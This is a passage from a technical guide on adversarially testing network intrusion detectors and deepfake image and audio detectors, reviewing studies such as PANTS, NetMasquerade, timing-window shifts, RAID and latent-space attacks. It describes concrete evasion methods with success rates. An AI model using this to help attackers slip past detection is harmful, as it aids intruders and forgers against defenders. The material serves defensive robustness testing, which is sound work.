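| Packets per second, both ways | Follows from duration and all packets | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The intruder controls the number, size and timing of the packets that the workstation sends, but can mostly only increase them. Sending fewer than 10 packets would mean making fewer guesses. The server determines what comes back. The table is based on the assumption that the server acknowledges each dummy packet with 60 bytes, which a tester would have to check against the real server.

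The last three features are calculated from the others, but a gradient attack in feature space does not enforce those relationships. Such an attack might produce an average gap of 1.2 seconds and leave the duration at 9 seconds. The intruder could achieve either value alone, since stretching the connection to 10.8 seconds gives the required gap. Achieving both would require the workstation to send 8.5 packets, which is impossible.

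Which traffic features the attacker controls depends on the attack. For example, an intruder who uploads stolen files may also run the server that receives them, and then controls both directions of the traffic. The test therefore needs a separate list of attacker-controlled features for each kind of attack.

### Constraints on a realistic test

Pierazzi and colleagues, who worked on Android malware, sort the constraints on altered objects into four types that apply equally well to traffic.

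Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. For the password guesser, these are adding, padding and delaying packets on the workstation's side. The transformations replace the perturbation budget used for images, because a budget of 0.15 per feature has no obvious meaning for a connection, while a limit of three seconds of delay does.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat two objects as equivalent if both pass every test in a chosen set. A claim of preserved semantics is therefore only as strong as the tests. For the password guesser, a tester could run the altered connection against a copy of the server and confirm that the server evaluated every guess.

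Traffic is plausible if a person who inspects it would accept it as genuine. Checking this usually requires human judgement. Plausibility matters little for traffic that nobody looks at, but it matters more if the operator investigates a sample of the connections that raised no alarm.

Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any processing of the object before it reaches the model. For example, a firewall may discard malformed packets before they reach the real detector. If the tester's software still counts those packets, the test doesn't measure how the attack would perform against that detector.

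An attack can fail by violating any one of the four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack that added entries to an Android app's list of permissions. The apps still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed the additions. Another attack altered programs so heavily that many stopped working. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their own attack to meet all four constraints, and it still evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

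The dummy packets in the table also show how side-effect features complicate the search. Suppose the detector gives lower scores to traffic with larger packets. Adding the dummy packets raises the average size from 100 to 233 bytes, as the intruder wants, but the server also sends five more packets, and these may raise the score by more than the larger average lowers it. Padding the existing packets would avoid this, if the login protocol tolerates padding. To catch such side effects, a tester has to recompute every feature from the altered packets after each change.

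### Finding realisable changes with a solver

PANTS, a tool from Jin and Apostolaki's *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (2024), combines an attack algorithm with a constraint solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or establishes that there are none. PANTS needs full access to the model, so it suits operators who want to test their own detector.

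The attack algorithm first generates altered feature values, ignoring the constraints. It uses PGD or, for models without usable gradients, a method that estimates them from the model's outputs. PANTS then ranks the features by how far the algorithm moved them. Starting with the one that moved most, it uses the solver to look for a packet sequence that has the altered value and obeys the rules on what the attacker may do. If such a sequence exists, PANTS keeps that value as a condition and adds the next feature. If none exists, it drops the value, but never the rules, and moves on. Finally, it recomputes the features of each sequence found and runs the classifier again, because a sequence that matches only some of the altered values may not fool the model.

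For example, a connection might have gaps of 1, 2 and 2 seconds between packets. The attacker can lengthen only the first and third gaps, by no more than 1 second (20% of the total duration). The attack algorithm proposes a longest gap of 4 seconds and an average gap of 2. The solver rejects the first condition because the attacker cannot make any gap longer than 3 seconds. It can meet the condition on the average by adding one second in total, for instance with gaps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds.

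The solver is slow on long connections. If it runs out of time, PANTS splits the connection into pieces and solves each one separately, and it inserts extra packets only at the end of a piece. With these shortcuts, PANTS produces about 1.7 samples a second but can miss traffic that would evade the detector.

Jin and Apostolaki name intrusion detection as one use of traffic classifiers, but none of their three tests used intrusion data. All three were general traffic classification:

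- deciding whether encrypted traffic passes through a virtual private network (VPN), with 8,577 flows
- identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced the traffic, with 7,134 flows
- inferring the picture resolution of video calls, with 37,274 samples of one second each

VPN detection is the task most like intrusion detection because it has two classes of traffic, one of which users may want to hide, but using a VPN is not an attack.

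For each task, they trained an ordinary neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a convolutional network and a transformer. They assumed two kinds of attacker. One controls one end of the connection and can delay traffic by up to 20% of its duration, insert up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the packets. The other is on the path between the two ends and can only delay packets. Each can alter traffic in only one direction.

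Across all these cases, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%. Jin and Apostolaki compared it with two earlier methods adapted to the same limits. Amoeba, which learns by trial and error how to alter each packet, reached 19.57%. BAP, which uses gradients to train a generator of perturbations, reached 10.31%. BAP's median covers fewer cases because it works only on the convolutional network and the transformer. It also could not enforce limits on a whole flow, such as the cap on total delay.

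Success rates vary widely around the medians. In the paper's opening example, where an app developer disguises traffic to get a faster route through the network, PANTS succeeded on 81% of samples against the ordinary neural network, 94% against the convolutional network and 99.8% against the transformer. Its results also varied less between runs than those of the other two methods, which helps an operator tell whether a new version of a detector is better than the last.

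An operator who cannot see inside a purchased detector could build a substitute model and run PANTS on that. For most pairs of models in the app-identification test, over half of the samples that fooled one model also fooled the other.

### Retraining on realisable traffic

Jin and Apostolaki also used their altered samples, with the correct labels, to retrain the classifiers. They compared this with three other ways of retraining, using the app-identification task and the attacker at one end of the connection:

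| Retraining method | Effect on resistance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace training samples with PGD-altered ones | Improved against PANTS and Amoeba | Fell |
| Add PGD-altered samples | No improvement | Stayed high |
| Add Amoeba samples | Improved against Amoeba only | Stayed high |
| Add PANTS samples | Improved against PANTS and Amoeba | Stayed high |

PGD altered the features without ensuring that any traffic could produce them. In these tests, training on the resulting samples either lowered accuracy or did not help. Operators therefore have a practical reason to insist on realisable samples even if they care only about hardening.

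Across all tasks, models and attackers, retraining with PANTS improved robustness by 57.65% against PANTS itself, 49.98% against Amoeba and 50.52% against BAP. Jin and Apostolaki report the average of these three, 52.7%. Retraining with Amoeba samples improved robustness by an average of 21.76%. The percentages appear to be relative reductions in attack success. If so, an attack that succeeded 80% of the time before retraining with PANTS would, on average, still succeed about 38% of the time afterward.

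Retraining also helped against stronger attackers than it had prepared the models for. One network became 72% more robust against an attacker with twice the original allowances who could also split packets. Jin and Apostolaki do not claim that the retrained models resist every attack, and all three attack methods could still find samples that fooled the models.

They claim that retraining left accuracy intact, which slightly overstates the result. The lowest accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.0% for VPN detection and from 76.7% to 74.0% for app identification. Losses of this size may be tolerable when sorting traffic by app, but on a network with a million benign flows a day, a false positive rate three percentage points higher would mean 30,000 more false alarms a day. These tasks don't show whether an intrusion detector would lose as much, so an operator who retrains this way should measure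 the false positive rate again at the threshold in use.

### Learning from blocked connections

PANTS uses full knowledge of the model, but an outside attacker may know only whether a connection got through. Some detectors sit in the traffic's path and drop whatever they classify as malicious, so the attacker can send harmless connections with the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack and infer from the replies which ones passed. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far an attacker can get with this one bit of feedback.

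The NetMasquerade attack has two parts. The first is a model trained on more than a million recorded connections to learn ordinary sequences of packet sizes and delays. The second learns by trial and error where to alter a malicious connection. At each step it either changes one delay or inserts a dummy packet, and the first model fills in values typical of benign traffic. NetMasquerade makes at most ten changes to a connection and does not change the contents of existing packets.

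Liu and colleagues used NetMasquerade to alter 12 kinds of malicious traffic from public datasets, then replayed it against six published detection systems. On average, 96.65% of the altered flows went undetected. Averages for individual systems ranged from 91.8% for Kitsune, which did best, to 98.8%. (The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but only the 91.8% in its results table fits the overall average.) NetMasquerade also evaded two of the systems after Liu and colleagues added a defence that guarantees resistance to small changes in feature space. Inserting a few packets can move the features further than the guarantee covers.

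The simplest attacks in the comparison may interest operators more because they use no feedback, and so resemble the blind changes that elShehaby and Matrawy considered the most practical attack. Random changes to timing left 11% to 22% of flows undetected on average, depending on the system. Combining these changes with inserted or duplicated packets left 39% to 53% undetected. The figures include any flows that the systems already missed before the changes, so they overstate the attacks' effect by an unknown amount.

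NetMasquerade typically needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes to finish learning. Against NetBeacon, one of the six systems, it averaged 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues say this volume is too low to set off scan alarms in mainstream products. However, each blocked probe is also a detection, so an operator who reviews blocked traffic may notice the probing. Unreliable feedback does not help the defender much. When 5% of the responses were wrong, the success rate fell by only about six percentage points on average.

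Against a detector that only alerts an analyst, NetMasquerade has nothing to learn from, and the random changes are the more relevant test.

### Shifting packets between time windows

An attacker who gets no feedback can still choose when to send packets. Detectors in industrial networks commonly group packets into fixed time windows and compute features for each window. Ennaji and colleagues tested an attack that shifts packets in time just enough to put them in a neighbouring window. Suppose the windows last two seconds and a connection has packets at 1.9, 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. The first window contains one packet and the second contains two. If the attacker delays the first packet by 0.2 seconds, the first window is empty and the second contains three.

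The attacker needs only a reasonable guess at the length and starting point of the windows, with no queries or model of normal traffic. Ennaji and colleagues limited each shift to the natural variation in the connection's timing and to a general maximum, which they raised in stages from 0.1 to 1 second. They tested three models on 14 categories of attack from two public industrial datasets.

The effect depended heavily on the flow. These are some of the success rates at the 1-second maximum:

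| Dataset | Attack category | Random forest | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | Scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT | Password attacks | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ToN-IoT | Ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| DataSense | Malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| DataSense | Distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

The attack can work only when a flow spans several windows and has packets close to the boundaries between them. An operator could check recorded attacks for such flows before running a full test.

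Part of the success in the last row comes from emptied windows, which Ennaji and colleagues count as evasion although the detector receives no record for them. They also calculated a rate that leaves these windows out, but the main results table gives only one figure per model. Counting windows can also mislead because an alarm in any one window exposes the whole connection, so the operator should count connections instead. If each window had a 40% chance of escaping and the chances were independent, a connection that spanned five windows would escape completely only about 1% of the time. Windows from one connection probably resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher.

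Larger timing shifts evade the detector more often but are also easier to notice. Ennaji and colleagues ran four timing monitors on one attack category. The share of attacked traffic that escaped all four fell from 84% with shifts of up to 0.1 seconds to 34% with shifts of up to 1 second.

*FEVA-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in industrial control systems, compares attackers with and without access to the detector's output. An attack that queried the detector and kept the altered values physically plausible and consistent over time did better than FGSM and PGD attacks transferred from a substitute model. Ennaji and colleagues also found that an attack with queries succeeded more often than their timing attack in the category they compared. However, the query attack altered feature values directly, so its advantage came partly from ignoring the constraints on real packets. It also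 used as many as 328,870 queries for a single attack category.

### Success rates with different meanings

The headline figures for the three attacks measure different things.

| | PANTS | NetMasquerade | Timing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General traffic classification | Intrusion detection | Industrial intrusion detection |
| Attacker knows | The whole model | Whether each probe got a reply | Own timing and roughly the window length |
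| Attacker changes | Delays, padding, extra packets | Delays, extra packets | Timing only |
| Success counted among | All original samples | All malicious flows | Windows detected before the attack |
| Reported success | 35.31% (median) | 96.65% (mean) | 0% to 96%, by category and model |

Only the timing study reports the attack success rate in the strict sense. The figure for NetMasquerade is the share of all malicious flows that went undetected, so the detection rate under attack was about 3%.

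The attacker with full knowledge has a lower success rate than the one who sees only replies, but the tasks, detectors and permitted changes all differ. The two figures therefore do not show which method is stronger or that traffic classifiers are safer than intrusion detectors.

Amoeba gives a better idea of how much the assumptions matter, because both groups tested it. Liu and colleagues let it split and pad packets without considering whether the receiving machine would reassemble them. On average, 65% to 96% of its flows evaded detection, depending on the system, although in some cases it could not produce packets of legal size. Jin and Apostolaki applied their limits on delay, padding and extra packets to Amoeba, and its median success rate was under 20%. The tasks were different, so the limits may not explain the whole gap, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the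 limits.

### Faults in the recordings

Most researchers test on public recordings of traffic, and faults in the recordings affect their results. Wrong labels, like those in the 2018 dataset that elShehaby and Matrawy used, can distort a success rate even if the attack works as intended. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flows labelled malicious are really benign, and before the attack the detector correctly passes those 50 and catches the other 950. An attack that hides 95 of the 950 has a success rate of 10%. Counting every undetected flow labelled malicious, as Liu and colleagues do, gives 14.5% (145 of 1,000).

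A correct label may still be too broad. In the newer of the two industrial datasets, the denial-of-service categories contain slow attacks that hold connections open. An operator worried about floods of traffic could easily misread the 96% in the table as a warning about floods.

Mixing traffic sources causes subtler problems. The botnet recordings that Liu and colleagues used contained almost no benign traffic, so they added some recorded on an internet backbone in August 2023. A detector trained on this mixture may learn to distinguish the two networks rather than malicious from benign traffic. NetMasquerade learned what normal traffic looks like from recordings made at the same point on the backbone two months earlier. Liu and colleagues say that the distributions of the two backbone datasets are not correlated. Even so, in the botnet tests the attacker imitated traffic from the same source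 as the detector's benign training data, which may have made evasion easier than it would be on an unfamiliar network.

How researchers split a recording into training and test sets also matters. Jin and Apostolaki split their samples at random. Their video-call samples are one second long, so neighbouring seconds of the same call could end up in different sets, and the model might score well partly by recognising a call from its training data. Ennaji and colleagues kept all windows from the same flow in the same set.

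An operator can avoid several of these faults by staging attacks on the network the detector will protect and recording benign traffic there in the same period. Putting each session, and preferably each day, entirely in either the training set or the test set prevents the overlap.

### Counting only attacks that still work

Testers sometimes use arithmetic checks to reject feature values that no traffic could produce. Ennaji and colleagues checked whether the packet count, duration and gaps in each window were consistent with one another. Roughly 44% to 67% of windows failed the check after attacks that altered features directly. But as many as 48% also failed in one category of the timing attack, even though Ennaji and colleagues had recomputed those features from shifted packets. Features computed correctly from real packets cannot contradict each other, so the check probably rejects some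 traffic that could exist. It is safer to build the altered packets, run them through the detector's own feature software and use the values it produces.

Valid packets may still carry an attack that no longer works. Liu and colleagues measured two kinds of flood and found that their changes hardly affected the bandwidth. For attacks that do harm through the contents of the packets, they reason that leaving the contents alone preserves the harm. This is plausible for spam but less certain for a botnet whose controller expects an answer within a set time. Jin and Apostolaki rely on a general rule that a delay of up to 20% does no damage, but a delay that is harmless to a file transfer could spoil a video call. Ennaji and colleagues shifted timestamps in recorded traffic, so no live machine could time out or resend a packet in response.

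A direct test needs a separate measure of success for each kind of attack. For password guessing, it could be the number of guesses a copy of the server checked; for file theft, the number of bytes that arrived intact; and for a flood, the slowdown that legitimate users of a test server experience. The tester should choose these measures before generating any samples, because they may be tempted to relax them afterwards.

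An attack's success rate can be much higher when measured on feature values than on traffic an attacker could send. In a hypothetical test, a gradient attack finds evasive feature values for 600 of 1,000 malicious flows that the detector previously caught. A solver finds packets that match those values, at least in part, for only 300 of them. When the detector's own software recomputes the features from these packets, 200 flows still evade detection, and the attack still works in 120 of those. The success rate is 60% in feature space, but only 12% for traffic that both evades the detector and carries a working attack.

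These checks also shrink the sample, sometimes until it is too small to support much of a conclusion. One category in the timing study had only about 16 suitable flows, and the neural network's average success rate of 53% had a standard deviation of 50 points between runs. Even in a single clean test, if 8 of 16 flows evaded the detector, the true evasion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

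## Testing a media detector with small changes to images and sound

A forger who alters a picture only has to keep it convincing, whereas an intruder who alters a connection has to obey the protocol, keep the attack working and accept whatever the other machine sends back. Most pixel values in a photograph can change by one or two on the 0 to 255 scale without anyone noticing, and thousands of samples in a second of speech can also change slightly without being noticed. Almost any combination of new values still makes a valid file. Someone testing a media detector can therefore skip most of the work of building realisable samples, but has to decide how large a change people would overlook.

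Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, point out that a forger who needs a profile photo for an invented person can use any convincing portrait. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, the forger needs about ten uploads on average to get one through. A test that allows only small changes to one fixed image therefore restricts the attacker more than many real situations do. Carlini and Farid still consider such a test useful, because a detector that fails under tight limits will probably fail under looser ones.

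### Measuring what people would notice

The simplest limit is the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. This limit is easy to enforce, but it ignores how the changes are arranged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of this by comparing the original and altered images in small windows. For a window x and its altered version y,

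SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + 6.5)(2σₓᵧ + 58.5) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + 6.5)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + 58.5)]

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. The constants are the usual ones for values from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. In the table, every pixel changes by exactly eight steps in a window whose average brightness is 100.

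| Change | Window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 8 steps brighter | Any | 0.997 |
| Each pixel randomly 8 steps up or down | Strong texture (variance 900) | 0.97 |
| Each pixel randomly 8 steps up or down | Smooth sky (variance 4) | 0.51 |

All three use the same pixel budget, but most viewers would notice only the speckled sky.

SSIM can give a high score to an image with an obvious change. One of Carlini and Farid's attacks puts a visible square of noise, 24 pixels wide, in the corner of a 224-pixel image. Even if SSIM were zero in every window that touched the square, the whole image would still score about 0.98. SSIM also compares an image with an original that the viewer never sees, so a different but equally convincing face would score badly, even though it might serve the forger just as well.

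A third measure, LPIPS, compares the two images through the internal features of a neural network, and lower values mean less difference. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a collection of altered images for testing detectors, report both measures:

| Pixel budget | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

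They decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, because neither measure establishes what a person would see.

Numerical measures are at least as unreliable for sound as for images. If you flip the sign of every sample in a mono recording, it sounds practically the same, but the mean square error is four times the recording's power. A listening test avoids this problem by asking people directly, but it is slow and expensive, and the result depends on the conditions. Listeners who wear headphones and can replay the original will notice changes that a call-centre employee would miss on a phone line. For both images and sound, the most informative test reproduces the conditions under which the fake has to convince someone.

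### From 0.95 to 0.0005

In 2020, one image detector looked unusually dependable because it recognised fakes from ten generators it hadn't been trained on and coped with blurring and JPEG compression. Its developers had trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on real photographs and fakes from a single generator. Carlini and Farid tried to make the detector accept 10,000 fakes as real.

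One white-box attack on a fake-image detector searched for the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. The changes were so small that saving the image as a PNG erased them, because PNG stores pixel values as whole numbers. A revised attack changed pixel values by only one step out of 255, which survives saving. Half of the fakes passed as real when the attack changed 1% of their pixels, and nearly all passed when it changed less than 11%.

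| Attack | Knowledge of the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change any pixel by one step | White-box | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Add the same visible noise patch to every fake | White-box | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Use one fixed setting for the generator's fine details | White-box | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Change pixels by one step, using a substitute model | Black-box | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means the detector rated the altered fake as more authentic than the real photograph in all but one of every 2,000 pairs.

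For the black-box attack, Carlini and Farid computed the changes using a substitute network of the same type as the target, but smaller and less accurate, with an AUC of 0.85. They call this the weakest of their attacks but the most realistic. However, they trained the substitute on fakes from the same generator that the target's developers had used. An outsider might not know which generator to use or which type of network to copy.

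The detector was also easier to fool than similar networks trained to recognise objects, which required changes roughly ten times as large. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training data contained a compression artefact. An operator can reduce the risk of such an artefact by giving real and fake training images the same file format and compression, as the dataset behind RAID does.

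Detectors and fakes have both changed since then. Most research now concerns diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Many detectors reuse large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Others need no training and instead pass an image through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses the image and rebuilds it. They treat an unusually accurate copy as a sign that the image is synthetic.

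*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two attacks on detectors of this last kind. One alters the image so that its compressed version moves as far as possible from the original's. The other directly maximises the difference between the altered image and the autoencoder's copy of it. Both make the copy less accurate, so the fake looks authentic. These detectors have no privately trained classifier, so an attacker who has the autoencoder already has the main part of the detector.

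### Transfer between image detectors

RAID tests whether changes computed on some detectors also fool others. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 real images and generated four fakes for each, one per text-to-image model. They attacked seven detectors at once by running PGD on the average of the detectors' losses, which favored changes that worked against several of them. They also used two other attack methods, and ran all three at pixel budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 altered images.

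Four of the seven detectors performed poorly on these images and had to be retrained before the attacks. The ResNet-50 that Carlini and Farid attacked had an AUC of only 0.46 on the new fakes, and retraining raised it to 0.99. The detectors were then highly accurate on unaltered images, but PGD with full access and a budget of 16/255 reduced the AUC of every detector to 0.05 or less.

An attacker without that access needs a good substitute. The table gives each detector's AUC after attacks at 16/255 that used different substitutes.

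| Detector attacked | One substitute of the same type | One substitute of another type | The other six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.26 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.13 |
| Classifier on CLIP's final features | 0.08–0.20 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.12 |
| Classifier on several CLIP layers | 0.04–0.06 | 0.49–0.68 | 0.05 |

Changes computed on a CLIP-based detector hardly affected the two ResNets. Carlini and Farid's 2020 black-box result now looks less general, because their substitute and target were both ResNets. But an attacker who doesn't know the target's type can attack several substitutes together, which worked against every detector in the table (last column). Results were similar for fakes from 11 other generators.

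The last column still favors the attacker, because the other six usually included one closely related to the target. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tested nine detectors that they had not used to make the images. Four were simple classifiers that they built on other pretrained networks, and the AUCs of these fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Other groups had developed and trained the other five. Three of those had their AUCs fall to between 0.56 and 0.67, and the AUCs of the remaining two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34.

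Some of the smaller falls in AUC may be due to noise in general rather than transfer. Three of the four simple classifiers lost only 13% to 15% at 16/255. In a separate check on the seven original detectors, random noise of the same size lowered the AUC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the budget. A tester should therefore always include random noise of the same size as a control.

In RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues measured attack success as the percentage fall in AUC, not as the share of detected fakes that become undetected. They also altered the real images, raising their scores while lowering those of the fakes, but a forger normally can't alter other people's photographs. Suppose every fake scores 0.9 and every real image scores 0.1. If the attack moves the fakes to 0.3 and the real images to 0.7, the AUC falls from 1 to 0. If it moves only the fakes, the AUC stays at 1, and the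 operator can catch them all again by setting the threshold at 0.2.

A small extra test ran 50 fake images and their altered versions through two commercial services. One service caught 33 of the unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones. The other caught 30 unaltered and 22 altered. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they are closer to what an operator needs than a change in AUC, because they measure the share of fakes caught at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

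Eddoubi and colleagues say that failing RAID shows a detector isn't robust, but a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. Results also depend on the attack used. At the smallest budget, PGD run against the other six detectors lowered the ResNet-50's AUC by 54%, while a method designed to exploit weaknesses that models share lowered it by 94%.

### Changing the generator's internal representation

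The attacks in RAID change pixels directly. Some teams in AADD-2025, a public competition, also attacked the numbers from which a generator produces the pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 teams received fakes in 16 groups, from older generative adversarial networks as well as diffusion models, in high and low quality. The teams had to make several classifiers accept the fakes as real while keeping each picture close to the original. Some of the classifiers were "blind", meaning the teams could not inspect them.

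For each classifier that an altered image fooled, the team earned points equal to the image's SSIM. With four classifiers, an image with an SSIM of 0.9 that fooled two would earn 1.8 points, while one with an SSIM of 0.6 that fooled all four would earn 2.4. The scoring therefore favours fooling more classifiers over staying close to the original image, and the total score alone is not enough to tell how a team balanced the two.

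*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. Many diffusion models work on a latent representation, a compact grid of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture. The attack converts the fake into this representation and runs the diffusion model's denoising process backwards for a step or two. It then adjusts the latent numbers to make the classifiers label the image real, and runs the denoising forwards again to finish the picture. If this fails, the attack allows a larger adjustment.

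Changing one latent number alters a whole patch of pixels together, and the decoder has learned to make such changes look natural. A pixel attack doesn't use a decoder this way and tends to add fine noise. *AVA* (2023) argues that pixel attacks often produce images that don't resemble natural pictures, which makes it easier to train a detector to resist them. Coherent changes may also transfer better between detectors because they affect textures and shapes that many detectors use, while fine noise can exploit quirks of a single model. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) also reported more realistic results from latent changes than from pixel changes, though on general image collections rather than media detectors.

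The most direct comparison comes from Pei and colleagues, who computed attacks on one classifier and tried them on another:

| Attack | Share that fooled the second classifier | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, budget 4/255 | 5% | 0.86 |
| Pixels, budget 8/255 | 15% | 0.79 |
| Pixels, budget 16/255 | 43% | 0.60 |
| Latent representation | 100% | 0.78 |

At nearly the same SSIM, the latent attack succeeded more than six times as often as the pixel attack. But this result covers only one pair of classifiers, and Pei and colleagues identify the pixel attack only as "traditional". Their latent attack also uses several established techniques for improving transfer, and it can enlarge the change until the attack succeeds. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from working in the latent representation.

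Battiato and colleagues conclude from the competition that latent attacks outperform pixel attacks, but the final scores support this only weakly. The winners scored 2,740, and the third-placed team scored 2,679 by spreading noise over the whole image, as Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*. A gap of about 2% could come from how well each team tuned its method. An operator should test with both kinds of attack, especially as hardening a detector against pixel noise may not protect it against latent changes.

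### Changes to sound

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested twelve detectors of synthetic speech on five datasets. Six of the detectors work on the waveform and six on spectrograms. The study separates statistical changes, which anyone can make without knowing the detector, from optimised changes, which use the detector's gradients. These are the average AUCs of the six waveform detectors:

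| Change | Kind | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 |
| Shift the pitch | Statistical | 0.57 |
| Smooth with a median filter | Statistical | 0.59 |
| Add random noise | Statistical | 0.52 |
| Store each sample less precisely | Statistical | 0.60 |
| FGSM | Optimised | 0.35 |
| PGD | Optimised | 0.09 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Optimised | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | Optimised | 0.55 |

Plain noise lowered the average about as much as two of the optimised attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. These two search for the smallest change that crosses the detector's threshold, so they may leave many fakes just past it, where most still outscore some real recordings. PGD keeps lowering the score and reverses the ranking almost completely.

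Averages also hide large differences between detectors. Median filtering reduced one detector's AUC from 0.73 to 0.12 but raised another's from 0.83 to 0.91. Resistance to statistical changes did not reliably predict resistance to PGD. One of the two detectors that Uddin and colleagues single out as relatively robust had an AUC of 0.82 after filtering and 0.80 after the loss of precision, but only 0.05 after PGD.

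The spectrogram detectors started higher, at 0.86, and the four statistical changes reduced their average to between 0.43 and 0.50. Their results for optimised attacks look unreliable, so the waveform results are safer to use. On one dataset, every spectrogram detector has exactly the same score for all four attacks, and the sixth detector's AUCs match the average of the other five.

Uddin and colleagues ran no listening test, so it is also unclear how many of these changes a listener would accept. They measured mean square error and SSIM, but only at mild settings, such as a pitch shift of one semitone, although their attacks included shifts of a whole octave. Random noise at the stated level should give a mean square error of 0.000001 on the waveform, but the reported values are at least a hundred times larger, so they are probably on some other scale.

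They conclude that optimised attacks preserve quality better than statistical ones. This is true of the average SSIM, because pitch shifting and filtering lower the average for statistical attacks. But added noise, which is also a statistical attack, had an SSIM of about 0.99, against roughly 0.95 for FGSM and PGD. The noise result is more worrying for an operator because adding noise takes no expertise.

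### Choosing the attacker and counting the misses

A white-box test estimates the worst case for a given budget and is the quickest way to compare two versions of a detector. But current evidence suggests that almost any detector without special hardening will fail it, so the result is a poor guide to how the detector would fare against an outsider. A transfer test is a better guide if at least one of the substitutes is of the same type as the target. Otherwise the detector may look safe only because the tester chose unsuitable substitutes. Every test should include statistical changes as the simplest attack and random noise as a control.

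The altered files should then go through the same processing as real uploads, since platforms commonly recompress and resize what they receive. Eddoubi and colleagues applied JPEG compression to their altered images and measured how far each AUC still fell below its original value. These are the results for the three CLIP-based detectors and the two ResNets:

| Budget | Detectors | Fall in AUC without compression | Fall in AUC with compression |
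|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | CLIP-based | 75–94% | 21–49% |
| 8/255 | ResNets | 54–73% | 48–55% |
| 16/255 | CLIP-based | 87–98% | 45–67% |
| 16/255 | ResNets | 74–87% | 73–83% |

Compression undid much of the attack on the CLIP-based detectors, especially at the smaller budget, but much less of the attack on the ResNets. Eddoubi and colleagues had not designed their changes to survive processing. An attacker who expects compression can include it in the search and keep only changes that still work afterwards, though the researchers think such changes would transfer less well. The organisers of AADD-2025 have added ordinary JPEG compression, a newer AI-based version of it and processing like that of social media to the next competition, according to IPLAB's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026*.

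The final result should be the number of fakes the detector still catches at the threshold in use, not the change in AUC. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fakes and an attack hides 60% of those (540), the detector still catches 360, so its detection rate under attack is 36%.

Recompression can cause misses even without an attack. Suppose the platform's compression alone reduces the number of fakes caught from 900 to 850, and attack and compression together reduce it to 500. The detection rate under attack is then 50%. If those 500 are all among the 850, the attack caused 350 of the misses, a success rate of 41% (350/850). A tester who compares the 500 with the original 900 gets 44% and blames the attack for misses that compression caused. The percentages with compression in the table above have the same flaw, since they compare each AUC with its value before any processing. To separate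 the two effects, the tester needs to run the same fakes through the detector unaltered, compressed only, and attacked and then compressed.

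## Testing a media detector with new generators and ordinary editing

A fake that no attacker has altered can still pass because its generator is new to the detector, or because the hosting platform has already removed the traces the detector relies on. Testing for this requires new samples but no gradients or substitute models, and the choice of samples greatly affects the result.

### Why an unaltered fake can pass

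Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in stages, which leaves faint regular patterns in the fine detail. A detector learns whatever best separates the fakes from the authentic files in its training data, and these patterns are often enough to do that. A new generator may leave different patterns, and ordinary handling can weaken or hide them. Compression discards fine detail first, resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and filming a screen adds a second camera's noise. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

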